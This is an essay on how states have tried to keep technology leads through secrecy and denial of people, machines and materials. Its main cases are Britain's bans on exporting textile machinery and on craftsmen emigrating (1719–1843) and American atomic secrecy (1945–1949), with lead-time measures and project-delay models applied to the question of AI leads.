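# Attempts to preserve technology monopolies through secrecy and resource denial, and what they suggest about AI leads

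## What a technology monopoly is and how to measure how long it lasts

A technology monopoly exists when only one state, firm or alliance can make or use a technology. The best-known example is the American monopoly of the atomic bomb, which began in July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), a history of the wartime programme that built the first bombs, describes this monopoly as short-lived.

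States that hold such a lead usually try to keep it. Over the past three centuries they have classified designs, forbidden craftsmen to emigrate, banned exports of machinery, bought up ores and talked allies into embargoes. These are all forms of denial, which is any act intended to keep a follower from getting knowledge, people, machines or materials it needs. The subject is topical again because a few American companies lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and their government restricts what rivals can buy. The older cases are the obvious evidence on how long such a lead can last.

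The United States guarded its atomic secrets throughout its monopoly, which lasted about four years, but this does not show that secrecy made it last that long. The Soviet Union started later, had fewer nuclear physicists and had suffered a ruinous war, so it would probably have finished later anyway.

### Lead time and delay from denial

So there are two quantities to keep apart:

Lead time = the follower's date − the leader's date

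Delay from denial = the follower's actual date − the date it would have reached without denial

"Date" means the date of reaching some stated capability, and the capability has to be the same for both sides.

The bomb fits the first formula unusually well. *The Trinity Test*, from the US energy department's OSTI, dates the first American explosion to 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* dates the Soviet one to 7 a.m. on 29 August 1949. The lead time was therefore about 49 months, which *International Day against Nuclear Tests*, from the test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO), rounds to four years. The two devices were also of the same type. A resolution of the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) had ordered an analogue of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in New Mexico.

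Lead time is always measured against a particular follower. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the first other country to test a bomb, but the United States still led Britain, which did not yet have one.

The second formula is much harder to use because one of its two dates is hypothetical. Any figure for the delay depends on an estimate of what the Soviet Union would have done without American secrecy and uranium purchases.

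A crude way to estimate how long denial delayed a rival is to compare the rival's pace with the leader's. Roosevelt gave his initial approval to the American effort in October 1941, about 45 months before the first test. The Soviet leadership set up its Special Committee for the bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. If the Soviet project had also taken 45 months, it would have finished in May 1949, and denial would account for only about three of the 49 months between the two countries' first tests. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Aaron Dennis in an American intelligence journal, makes a similar comparison. It says that even with plans obtained through espionage, the Soviets needed four years to build a nuclear industry, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took.

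The three-month figure is unreliable and could be too low or too high. The Americans had to find out whether a bomb was possible at all and explored several routes to it. A follower with free access to their reports and suppliers might have needed far less than 45 months, in which case denial delayed the Soviets by much more than three months. On the other hand, the Soviet Union had only about 140 physicists working on nuclear questions at the end of 1945, according to Chernyshev's (2025) history of the project, and might have needed longer than the Americans even with that access.

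Chernyshev, who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov and writes with open pride in its achievements, thinks an earlier government decision to speed up the project would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because the Soviet Union lacked natural uranium before August 1945. If he is right, how much of the delay came from denial depends on why uranium was lacking. American and British purchases of ore abroad may have contributed, but any delay because Soviet geologists had not yet found ore at home can't be attributed to denial. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, points to other factors in the bomb's timing that American policy did not control, chiefly strong pre-war physics and the top priority the project received after Hiroshima.

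"Without denial" is most usefully defined as the leader publishing, trading and letting its specialists travel as it would in an ordinary industry. A baseline in which the leader gives the follower a finished reactor would be much more generous, and would make almost any refusal look effective. The actual date reflects denial as the leader carried it out, including any leaks. The delay caused by denial can be zero, or even negative if a ban provokes the follower into an effort it would not otherwise have made.

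### What a leader can withhold

A leader can withhold written knowledge, skilled people, machines or materials. Written knowledge is the easiest to lose, because one spy with access to the right file can take it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define such explicit knowledge as information in words or symbols that people can store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files.

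Skilled people are valuable because of tacit knowledge, which is skill that someone learns by doing or from a practitioner and cannot fully write down. Dennis's example is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often failed until they had help from one of his students. Written knowledge also seems to have been insufficient for designing nuclear weapons. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 and gave its designers all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, the first laboratory. Their first two tests fizzled, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. A lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain these failures, because the designers were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials.

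MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Dennis makes the more modest claim that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a follower's programme, but it makes early failures more likely and adds expense and delay.

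Tacit knowledge can also be built into machines over time. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on a technician with the knack of making it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into equipment that any laboratory can buy. A leader who first protects a skill by keeping craftsmen from going abroad may therefore later need to control access to machines.

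To deny a follower machines or materials, a leader looks for a chokepoint: an input that the follower needs, that few suppliers make and that is hard to replace. If the leader does not control the supply, it can try preclusive buying, which means buying a material to keep it from a rival, whether or not the buyer needs it. *Preclusive Purchasing* (Taillard 2012) notes that the extra demand raises the price and that the remaining supply may also fall short. During the Second World War, the Americans bought up Spanish wolfram, the ore of tungsten, which Germany needed to harden steel. *A Wolfram in Sheep's Clothing* (Caruana and Rockoff 2001) found that the purchases made Germany pay more for tungsten and use less of it. Germany still got some, and the paper suggests that special circumstances, including the naval blockade, help to explain the success.

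When a follower is denied an input, it makes the input at home, finds another source or switches to a method that does not require it. A chokepoint lasts only as long as this substitution is slow or expensive.

### The critical path

If a leader does slow the follower down in obtaining one of these inputs, the delay to the follower's finish date depends on where that input fits into the project.

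In a simplified example, a follower needs both a design and a material to build a weapon. The design takes two years and making the material takes four. The follower works on both at once, so the project takes four years. If the follower steals the design on the first day, the project still takes four years, because the material isn't ready any sooner. If the leader instead delays the material by one year, the project takes five years.

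The material strand is this project's critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. The design strand has two years of slack, meaning it can slip by two years without delaying the project. Secrecy that delays the design by one year therefore does not extend the leader's monopoly, and secrecy that delays it by three years extends the monopoly by one. This assumes that the strands run in parallel. If the follower could not begin on the material until it had the design, the project would take six years, and stealing the design would save two years instead of none.

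Operations researchers have worked this out in general form. In the model of Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, each task has a normal duration t and a delay d that the leader can impose on it, for instance by an embargo on a key material. Let x be 1 for the tasks that the leader acts against and 0 for the rest. In the simplest version:

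Finishing time T(x) = the largest total of (t + d·x) along any path from start to finish

Delay from denial = T(x) − T(0)

where T(0) is the finishing time when the leader does nothing. This is the second formula from above, with the unobserved date now broken down into tasks that one can at least argue about separately.

The leader can sometimes delay a rival's project more by targeting a task off the critical path. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) reports that military planners typically assume they should target only the critical path, and it gives a counterexample. In a small project, the leader can delay any one of the critical tasks by two weeks, or delay a noncritical task that has two weeks of slack by six weeks. Delaying the noncritical task pushes the finish back by four weeks, twice as much as delaying any single critical task.

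In the full model, the follower also sees what the leader has done and responds. It spends extra money to speed up some tasks and picks whichever of three uranium enrichment methods will now finish soonest. Switching methods can remove much of a delay that first appeared large, so the best targets are tasks that every method requires. One such task in the case study of an imaginary mid-sized country is "cascade loading", or filling the linked enrichment units with uranium gas. It remains a weak point however much effort the leader can put in.

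The model is more useful for organising questions about history than for answering them, because it assumes that the leader knows every task and how long each one takes. Leaders in the past did not know this, and historians often have to guess.

### Which finishing line

Lead time can be observed, but its length depends on which milestone marks its end. The follower's first working copy, production at scale, and parity with the leader are all defensible choices.

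At the end of 1949, a few months after their first test, the Soviets had 19 kg of plutonium by Chernyshev's figures, while American reactors had produced about 950 kg. The yearly estimates of warheads in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table that an Indian disarmament coalition reposted, make it possible to date later milestones as well:

| Size of stockpile | United States | Soviet Union | Lead time |
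|---|---|---|---|
| First warhead | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| 100 warheads | 1948 | 1953 | 5 years |
| 1,000 warheads | 1952 | 1959 | 7 years |
| 5,000 warheads | 1957 | 1964 | 7 years |

The figures are annual, so each lead time could be off by most of a year. Still, the American lead was clearly longer at 1,000 warheads than at one warhead. Parity was even further away, since in 1964 the Soviet stockpile was about a sixth the size of the American one.

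The American lead in hydrogen bombs, by contrast, lasted little more than a year at most, going by Vaynman and Williams (2005). The United States first tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and they count both the United States and the Soviet Union as having such weapons by 1953.

A lead can be measured in years or in units of capability. Koenig's 1992 essay *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag* calls the first a lag and the second a gap, and shows that they can move in opposite directions. In his example, a leader's capability doubles every five years and a follower's every three and a third. Between 1970 and 1990 the follower's lag halves, from 20 years to 10, while the gap grows from 15 units to 192. The effect is stronger when the technology grows faster. In the warhead figures, the gap also grew, from 234 in 1949 to almost 26,000 in 1964, even though the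 American advantage as a ratio fell from 235 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Whether the Soviets were catching up over those fifteen years therefore depends on the measure used.

The best endpoint for measuring how long a monopoly lasts depends on what the leader wants to use it for. If the leader wants to make threats without fear of retaliation in kind, its lead starts to lose value once the follower has a few usable weapons, and parity hardly matters. If the leader expects to win a long war by outproducing the follower, the follower's first test matters less than its factories. The choice of endpoint also affects how much delay is measured from denial. A stolen blueprint mostly helps the follower build its first working copy sooner, while a shortage of machines or ore can slow production for years afterward.

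The main cases differ in which inputs the leader held back, and so in which part of the follower's project it could hope to slow:

| Case | Dates | What the leader withheld | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery | 1719–1843 | Craftsmen and machines | Foreign manufacturers |
| American atomic secrecy | 1945–1949 | Written knowledge and contact with skilled people | The Soviet Union above all, but also Britain |
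| Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body for controlling uranium and thorium supplies | From June 1944 | Materials | The Soviet Union above all |
| CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports | 1949–1994 | Machines, materials and technical knowledge | Communist states |
| Advanced AI | Under way | Chips, research methods and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | China above all, and rival companies |

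## Banning the export of machines and the emigration of craftsmen: Britain, 1719–1843

Britain began restricting exports of textile machinery in 1695, when Parliament banned the export of stocking frames (knitting machines). Its first act against luring craftsmen abroad followed in 1719, half a century before mechanised cotton spinning. The immediate worry was that agents of John Law, a Scottish financier then at the height of his power in France, were recruiting British workmen. According to a book extract from Grove Atlantic, the government mainly feared losing iron founders and watchmakers, and textiles became the chief target of foreign spies only after the middle of the century.

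### The laws

Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of craftsmen and the export of machinery. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Act | What it banned | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1719 (5 Geo. I c. 27) | Enticing craftsmen to work outside the king's dominions | Fine of up to £100 and three months in prison |
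| 1750 (23 Geo. II c. 13) | Enticing craftsmen from any manufacture; exporting tools for wool or silk | £500 and a year in prison for each craftsman; £200 and loss of the tools |
| 1774 (14 Geo. III c. 71) | Exporting tools for cotton and linen | Similar to the 1750 penalties for tools |
| 1781 (21 Geo. III c. 37) | Exporting textile machines, or models and plans of them | Similar |
| 1785 and 1786 (25 Geo. III c. 67 and 26 Geo. III c. 89) | Exporting equipment for the metal trades, and from 1786 for paper, glass, pottery and leather | Similar |

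Jeremy dates the first two acts to 1718 and 1749, following an official table. Other writers date the acts a year later because both parliamentary sessions ran over a new year.

The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed summaries of the acts as a warning, and these summaries show how enforcement was meant to work. A justice of the peace with a sworn complaint could order the arrest of a recruiter or of a craftsman preparing to leave. A court could then hold the craftsman until he gave security that he would stay. Ambassadors and consuls could order home any craftsman already practising or teaching his trade abroad. If he did not return within six months, he forfeited his property in Britain, could no longer inherit there and lost his status as a subject.

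Customs officers could seize banned tools on board ship, and the officer who made the seizure kept half of what they fetched at auction. A captain who knowingly let tools aboard was fined £100. A customs officer who let them through was fined the same amount and lost his post.

The power of recall had some early success. Diplomats' warnings brought home some of the men Law's agents had taken to France, though the collapse of Law's schemes in 1720 must have helped. A few of the recruiters soon went back.

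The laws had gaps. The ban on enticing people abroad applied only to countries outside the king's dominions, so a spinner could lawfully sail to Philadelphia until American independence. The 1750 act likewise let wool and silk tools go to the colonies. The Gazette's summary of the later acts omits that exception and describes a ban on loading the goods onto any ship not bound directly for a British or Irish port. Parliament also exempted the cheap hand cards that workers used to comb fibres before spinning, to protect the jobs of the people who made them.

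Parliament lifted the restrictions in stages. In 1824 it let craftsmen emigrate. In 1825 it repealed many of the old provisions on machinery, but it kept a ban on exporting machines under customs law and let the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, license exceptions. A customs act of 1833 continued this arrangement, and Parliament ended it in August 1843.

### What Jeremy found in the official records

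*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) traces the laws from 1780 to 1843 through the papers of the Privy Council, the Board of Trade and the customs service. Jeremy concludes that officials were very ingenious, but that the policy became harder to enforce and more inconsistent over time.

Stopping craftsmen from emigrating was hard because they looked like any other passengers. Officials could make a traveller swear that he was not a craftsman. Jeremy found few documented cases of perjury, but one appears in a letter of January 1817 from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked whether he had taken a false oath to get out of England, he answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, to the effect that the man who imposes an oath makes it, not the man who takes it.

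Machines were bulkier, but the customs service was weak. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. British diplomats rarely identified offenders abroad. The exception was Phineas Bond, the consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

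Once a smuggler can insure a machine, the ban works much like an export tax. Say a machine costs £100 and the insurer charges £30. A foreign mill will then buy the machine only if it expects to gain more than £130 from it. Such a ban does little to stop the first few machines, which go to the mills that expect to gain the most, but it does more to slow the machine's spread after that.

Jeremy also used records of prosecutions and a customs file of seizures that begins in 1825. Neither can show how much got through. A year with many seizures might mean that officers were catching more smugglers or that smuggling had increased.

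The policy contradicted itself in several ways. The law forbade exporting plans of machines, but British patentees had to file descriptions of their inventions, and British encyclopaedias printed engravings of them. After 1824 a mechanic could freely emigrate and build abroad a machine he could not legally export. Under the licensing system, the Board of Trade was more willing to allow exports of machine tools than of the newest spinning machinery, even though foreign workshops needed machine tools to make their own spinning machinery.

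A change in the technology was behind this. In the 1780s, much of the important knowledge was tacit and held by individual craftsmen, but by the 1820s more of it was built into the machines and the precision tools that made them. According to the blogger's notes, the know-how passed from individuals to small teams of specialists and then to machine tools, while British policy failed to keep pace.

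### How the machines left Britain

The table below gives the lead time for five transfers, measured from first practical use in Britain to first working use abroad. The dates are the ones usually given, and several are approximate.

| Technology and destination | First use in Britain | Working use abroad | Lead time | What carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny, France (John Holker) | About 1764 | About 1771 | About 7 years | A machine, and workmen |
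| Spinning jenny, Philadelphia (Joseph Hague) | About 1764 | 1774–1775 | About 10 years | A person |
| Water frame, Rhode Island (Samuel Slater) | 1771 | 1790 | About 19 years | A person |
| Woollen machinery, Verviers in modern Belgium (William Cockerill) | 1770s and 1780s | About 1800 | Roughly 15 to 25 years | A person |
| Power loom, Massachusetts (Francis Cabot Lowell) | About 1803 | 1814 | About 11 years | A visitor's knowledge of the design |

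Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government for several decades. *On Early Technology Transfer*, from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, describes him collecting samples, tools and technical details and enticing experienced workmen to France. The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once, reached France through his family only a year after James Hargreaves patented it.

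But the jenny spread much less in France than in Britain. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, cites an estimate of 900 jennies in France in 1790, compared with 18,000 in Britain. Britain's lead was short if measured to the first French jenny, but Britain was still far ahead in scale of production in 1790.

The French royal government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers in machine building. Between 1786 and 1789, hundreds of English-style carding and spinning machines came into operation across nearly every major industrial district in France, though not all of them worked as well as the originals. Private firms also recruited abroad. In Toulouse, François-Bernard Boyer-Fonfrède hired 12 engineers from Britain to build a six-storey, water-powered mill for more than 500 workers. Once British experts were in France, other employers could hire them too.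 When the engineers had finished the mill, a firm in Aix hired three of them and a firm in the Gironde hired another.

Two episodes in Philadelphia allow a rough comparison between the arrival of a craftsman and the arrival of a machine. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and within a year had built the first spinning jenny known in the city. He broke no law by going, since Pennsylvania was still a British colony. In 1783 someone in England managed to send over a spinning mule, a newer and more complicated machine, but Hague could not assemble it. Jeremy takes this as a sign that the machinery was of little use at first without a mechanic who already understood it.

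Slater was such a mechanic. He had trained in Derbyshire on Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered machine that drew out cotton fibres between pairs of rollers. Jeremy reports that Slater decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had awarded £100 to a machine builder named John Hague. Slater landed at New York in 1789, then went to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had some spinning frames that would not run properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery from memory, and it was spinning by December 1790.

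In the same year William Pollard of Philadelphia petitioned for an American patent on a water frame of his own. It had two pairs of rollers where Arkwright's had four, which Jeremy thinks would have seriously limited how far it could draw out the cotton, but it apparently included two later English improvements to the winding. So knowledge of the design was crossing the Atlantic fairly quickly but incompletely, and someone with only part of it could end up with a worse machine than the original.

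Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, had looked for work in Russia and Sweden before the cloth makers of Verviers hired him in 1799. The town was then under French rule, so he was working in enemy territory. His case is the hardest to put a date on, because machines for carding and spinning wool spread gradually through Yorkshire, with no clear year of arrival.

Lowell was a Boston merchant, and Jeremy lists his visit in 1810–1811 among the most effective industrial espionage in Britain's early mills. He studied the power loom and then had a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, work out a version at Waltham, Massachusetts. Measured from Edmund Cartwright's first loom patent in 1785, the lead was 29 years instead of 11. But Cartwright's loom was barely usable, and it gave British weavers little advantage over American ones until after 1800.

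In four of the five cases, skilled people carried much of the technology abroad. Lowell was not a mechanic, but by 1814 New England had mechanics of its own who could work from a good description.

### The argument over repeal

Textile manufacturers bought machines and sold yarn and cloth, so they had reason to want to keep the machines from foreign mills, while machine makers wanted more customers. The two groups were divided throughout the debate, though never completely.

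In 1786 two manufacturers, Joseph Smith and Robert Peel, declared that nobody could say how soon foreigners would obtain the machines, but that Britain's experience in using them was so great an advantage that they would not fear the competition. By the 1820s many cotton masters were more worried. Many men in Manchester, soon to be the centre of the free-trade movement, wanted free trade in corn but a ban on exporting spinning machines.

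A parliamentary select committee under Joseph Hume, a radical MP, looked into the question in 1824. Its resolutions on the laws on craftsmen, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, said that many able men had gone abroad despite the laws and that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop a man who was determined to go. Workmen did not clearly understand the penalties but resented them, since a capitalist could take his money wherever he liked. The committee also found that many craftsmen abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they wrongly believed they would be punished. To that extent, the law helped Britain's competitors keep British skill. The committee called for complete repeal, and Parliament agreed within months.

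Machinery was harder, and the committee put it off to the next session. The witnesses of 1824 and 1825 disagreed about what a foreigner needed in order to copy a machine, and whether any ban can work depends largely on the answer. According to Jeremy's summary of their evidence, Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought that the French could build the improved machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that even a model would not be enough, and that copying required a full-size "pattern machine". William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, took a position in between, saying that the French already had English machines but had failed to get them working.

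Each answer suited the person giving it. A ban on machines was pointless if drawings were enough, and Maudslay's trade should then be free to export, but the ban was worth having if only a real machine would do. Jeremy's less cynical explanation is that the witnesses had different experience. The London engineers had built hardly any textile machinery, and Maudslay, a pioneer of precision metal-cutting tools, probably overrated what foreigners could do before they had such tools.

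The result was the licensing compromise of 1825. Some MPs already found it odd to restrict machines when mechanics could by then go where they chose. In one debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, a speaker says he cannot see why the two should be treated differently, but he declines to propose repeal without a further inquiry because the manufacturers are so alarmed.

The mathematician Charles Babbage made the machine makers' case in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, part of his 1832 book on the economics of manufacturing. He argued that the ban sacrificed the makers of machines to the people who used them, and he expected the makers to become far more numerous once they were free to export. He also thought that the ban's defenders relied too much on stopping knowledge at the border and underestimated how much machines would keep improving. The last point has some force,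 because a foreign mill with last year's machine is still behind if Britain has a better one this year.

Some industrialists also feared that cutting foreigners off would spur them to greater efforts, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*.

A second select committee reviewed the machinery ban in 1841 and recommended repeal. Hansard records petitions for free export from Leeds and Staley Bridge, both textile towns, so manufacturers disagreed about the ban. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal bill in the Commons in August 1843. James Stuart-Wortley supported it, arguing in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery* that no other article was banned from export, and that this ban had entirely failed to keep machines from foreigners while depriving Britain of a valuable trade.

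Opposition to lifting the ban lasted to the end. Hansard records a speaker in the Lords objecting to giving foreigners an advantage that Britain might keep for itself. The government replied by admitting that it could not enforce the ban, because people would smuggle the machines out.

### French cotton spinning behind the blockade

If machines and workmen were reaching France from the 1770s, it is puzzling that France mechanised so slowly. The economist Réka Juhász tested one possible reason, that British yarn was too cheap for French spinners to compete with. She published the study in 2018 as *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, but the figures here come from her 2015 working paper.

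War disrupted trade with Britain from 1803, and in late 1806 Napoleon declared a blockade meant to keep all British goods out of the Continent. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British machine-spun yarn did in London. Napoleon could police only the coasts he controlled, so British yarn kept arriving by roundabout routes, through Gibraltar and Malta in the south and through Gothenburg and Heligoland in the north.

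This gave Juhász a natural experiment. Northern France had received its British yarn straight across the Channel, but smugglers now had to take a much longer route from London. Routes to the south changed much less. Juhász used shipping records to reconstruct the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average effective distance rose from 379 to 1,055 land kilometres.

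She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, using this equation:

S = α + δ + γ·ln(D) + ε

S is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants, and D is the effective distance to London. α stands for anything permanent about a department, such as its rivers, δ for anything that changed across the whole empire between the two years, and ε for whatever is left over. The coefficient of interest, γ, measures how much faster spinning grew where British yarn became harder to get.

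Her estimate of γ is 33.11, so a department whose effective distance doubled would have gained about 23 more spindles per thousand people (33.11 × ln 2) than one whose distance stayed the same. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the shock raises a department's predicted capacity by about as much as the average department had in 1812.

Over the same years, the number of spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to around 1.4 million. Growth was strongest along the Channel, while firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt.

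This design could mislead if the north was pulling ahead for some other reason. Juhász therefore checked wool spinning and leather tanning, which had no new technology and in which Britain traded less, and found that they did not shift in the same way. She also looked at 1794 to 1803, before the blockade, and found a small effect that disappeared once she controlled for access to large towns.

The advantage also persisted. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. This does not prove that French spinners could have survived free trade, because France kept high barriers against British cotton goods after 1815. Juhász points to rising French exports as evidence that some firms could compete. Pseudoerasmus (2016) is more doubtful. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*,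 a blog post on economic history, he or she finds French cotton strikingly backward as late as 1860 and suspects that continued protection was partly why.

γ measures the effect of protection from imports, not the effect of the British ban on exporting machinery. Every department faced the same ban in both 1803 and 1812, so α and δ absorb any effect it had on French spinning as a whole.

The study still bears on the ban indirectly. French spinning capacity almost quadrupled in nine years while Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the recruitment of its spinners. The machines were cheap and most French firms probably still worked them by hand, so French workshops could make them in quantity once it was profitable. By 1803, access to machines was not on the critical path. The constraint in much of northern France was that spinning was unprofitable. Britain had been holding French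 industry back by selling yarn to France, and Napoleon stopped those sales.

### How much the laws slowed diffusion

Juhász nonetheless thinks the ban mattered. In her account, the French could get blueprints and some English and Irish engineers, but never had the broad access to skill that free trade in machines and free movement of workers would have brought. (She dates the end of both bans to 1843, although the ban on emigration ended in 1824.) The American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), a summary of her study, goes further and states that Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers at home.

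This seems to conflict with the evidence Hume's committee heard that many able craftsmen had left. But both could be true, because a few hundred emigrants would look like many to a committee and still be a tiny share of the British workforce. That small share doesn't show that the law kept the others at home. Most people do not emigrate, especially to a country at war with their own, and British craftsmen had good wages and family where they were.

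The best evidence that the laws had some effect is from before about 1800. The failure to assemble the mule in Philadelphia shows that a smuggled machine could be useless without someone who understood it, and the law made such people riskier to recruit. A determined firm or government could still recruit them, as Boyer-Fonfrède did when he hired twelve.

Rhode Island got the water frame 19 years after Britain, but the laws account for only part of that gap. For much of that period the Americans were fighting Britain or quarrelling with it, and Arkwright's patents restricted the machine within Britain until the mid-1780s. Even if Americans had been free to buy frames and hire mechanics from the peace of 1783, they could hardly have been spinning before 1784. Slater was spinning at the end of 1790, so the laws cannot have delayed them by much more than six years. The delay was probably shorter,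 since American investors in the 1780s were short of money and had to compete with large imports of cheap British cloth.

The British bans could have delayed the power loom even less, since only three or four years passed between Lowell's visit and a working loom at Waltham. During those years, the aftermath of an American trade embargo and then a war kept out British cloth and made weaving in the United States more attractive, much as Napoleon's blockade helped French spinners.

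Part of any delay was also due to private secrecy, which would have existed without the statutes. British mill owners built high walls and gatehouses and turned strangers away. Jeremy notes that craftsmen were also reluctant to teach foreigners, because they knew it would eventually lower their own wages. One Norfolk manufacturer let foreigners in, expecting that the sight of a complicated machine would discourage them.

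If the ban had been the main reason French cotton lagged behind, the gap should have narrowed quickly after repeal in 1843, when anyone could buy the latest British machine. Pseudoerasmus's evidence indicates that it was still wide 17 years later. French tariffs complicate the comparison, as does cheaper French labour, which made it sensible for firms to use fewer machines, but the persistent gap still suggests that the ban was not the main cause.

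The evidence suggests that the laws delayed the first working copies by a few years at most, and that the effect was largest while few people had the skill. The laws may have slowed the wider spread of machines for longer, by making each machine more expensive and each expert harder to hire, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of British yarn prices. After 1825 the delay was probably slight.

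The drawbacks are easier to see. Britain restricted the movement of its skilled workers for over a century and gave up part of the export trade in machinery, some of it to emigrants. Cockerill's family later built large works in and around Liège, which supplied machines to continental mills that British makers could not lawfully serve.

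## Keeping knowledge secret: the American atomic bomb, 1945–1949

After Hiroshima, many Americans talked about "the secret of the atomic bomb" as though it were a single fact that a spy could memorise. The knowledge behind the bomb came in at least four layers, and some were much harder to keep secret than others:

| Layer | What an outsider could know by the end of August 1945 | What was still secret |
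|---|---|---|
| That a bomb works | Everything | Nothing |
| The physics | The principles, from pre-war journals and the official Smyth Report | Many exact measurements |
| The design | The general idea of firing one piece of uranium into another | Implosion, and nearly all the engineering |
| The industrial know-how for making plutonium and enriched uranium | Which processes worked, and roughly how large the plants were | The working details |

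The Americans lost the first layer of secrecy as soon as they used the bomb, because other governments no longer had to wonder, as the Americans had, whether one was possible. *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to the American secrecy system, counts Hiroshima as the first "declassification" of atomic information and Nagasaki as the second, since the Nagasaki bomb showed that plutonium could fuel a weapon.

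Physicists had worked out much of the second layer before the war. They began to censor themselves in 1940 and 1941, when Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley sent a journal two letters on its discovery of plutonium but delayed their publication until 1946. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, did not think the basic idea of an atomic bomb had involved any secrets. Secrecy News (2021) contrasts this with his later remark about the hydrogen bomb: "this time we have a real secret to protect."

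The government itself published part of the third and fourth layers. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written an overview of the project for General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, and the government released it a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki. A physicist reviewing the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* for *Inference* (2021) explains that Groves wanted to show how the project had spent so much money. Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, drew up rules for what Smyth could include.

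The report does not mention implosion, the method used at Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. But it describes at length the enormous effort needed to produce plutonium, as well as four ways of separating uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from ordinary uranium. Unlike the Americans, a follower with the report could choose one route at the start and put all its money and engineers into it.

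In 1946, a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest reportedly used the Smyth Report to calculate the size of an atomic bomb, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. But Wellerstein argues that officials used the release of some information to reinforce the importance of withholding the rest. After August 1945, project scientists could discuss what was in the report but had to keep quiet about everything else.

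### Badges, clearances and Restricted Data

During the war, Groves relied on compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what the job required. At Los Alamos, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could know. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical area, but nobody was to tell them anything classified. Clerks with blue badges could learn names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries with red badges could know a great deal about their own jobs but nothing else. Scientists with white badges had the widest access, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly colloquium where they could talk to one another.

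Compartments limit what any one person can betray, but they also stop people from hearing about work that would help them. Oppenheimer's colloquium was a deliberate exception for the people who most needed to exchange ideas. It also let a spy with a white badge learn about much more than his own work.

Congress replaced these wartime arrangements with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August. The act transferred the whole field of atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and *Security Classification of Information* describes it as continuing the Manhattan Project's comprehensive and rigid controls.

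The act's central category, "restricted data", covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided was safe to publish.

Normally, information is not secret until an official decides that it is sensitive and classifies it. Under the 1946 act, information on these subjects was secret from the start, and releasing it took an official decision. A university physicist with no government contract could in principle create restricted data by having an idea at home. People later called such information "born secret", though the phrase isn't in the act. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021) quotes Wellerstein's more careful wording, that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that information could be born secret.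 On that reading, it covered new information from anyone anywhere, including scientists in Britain.

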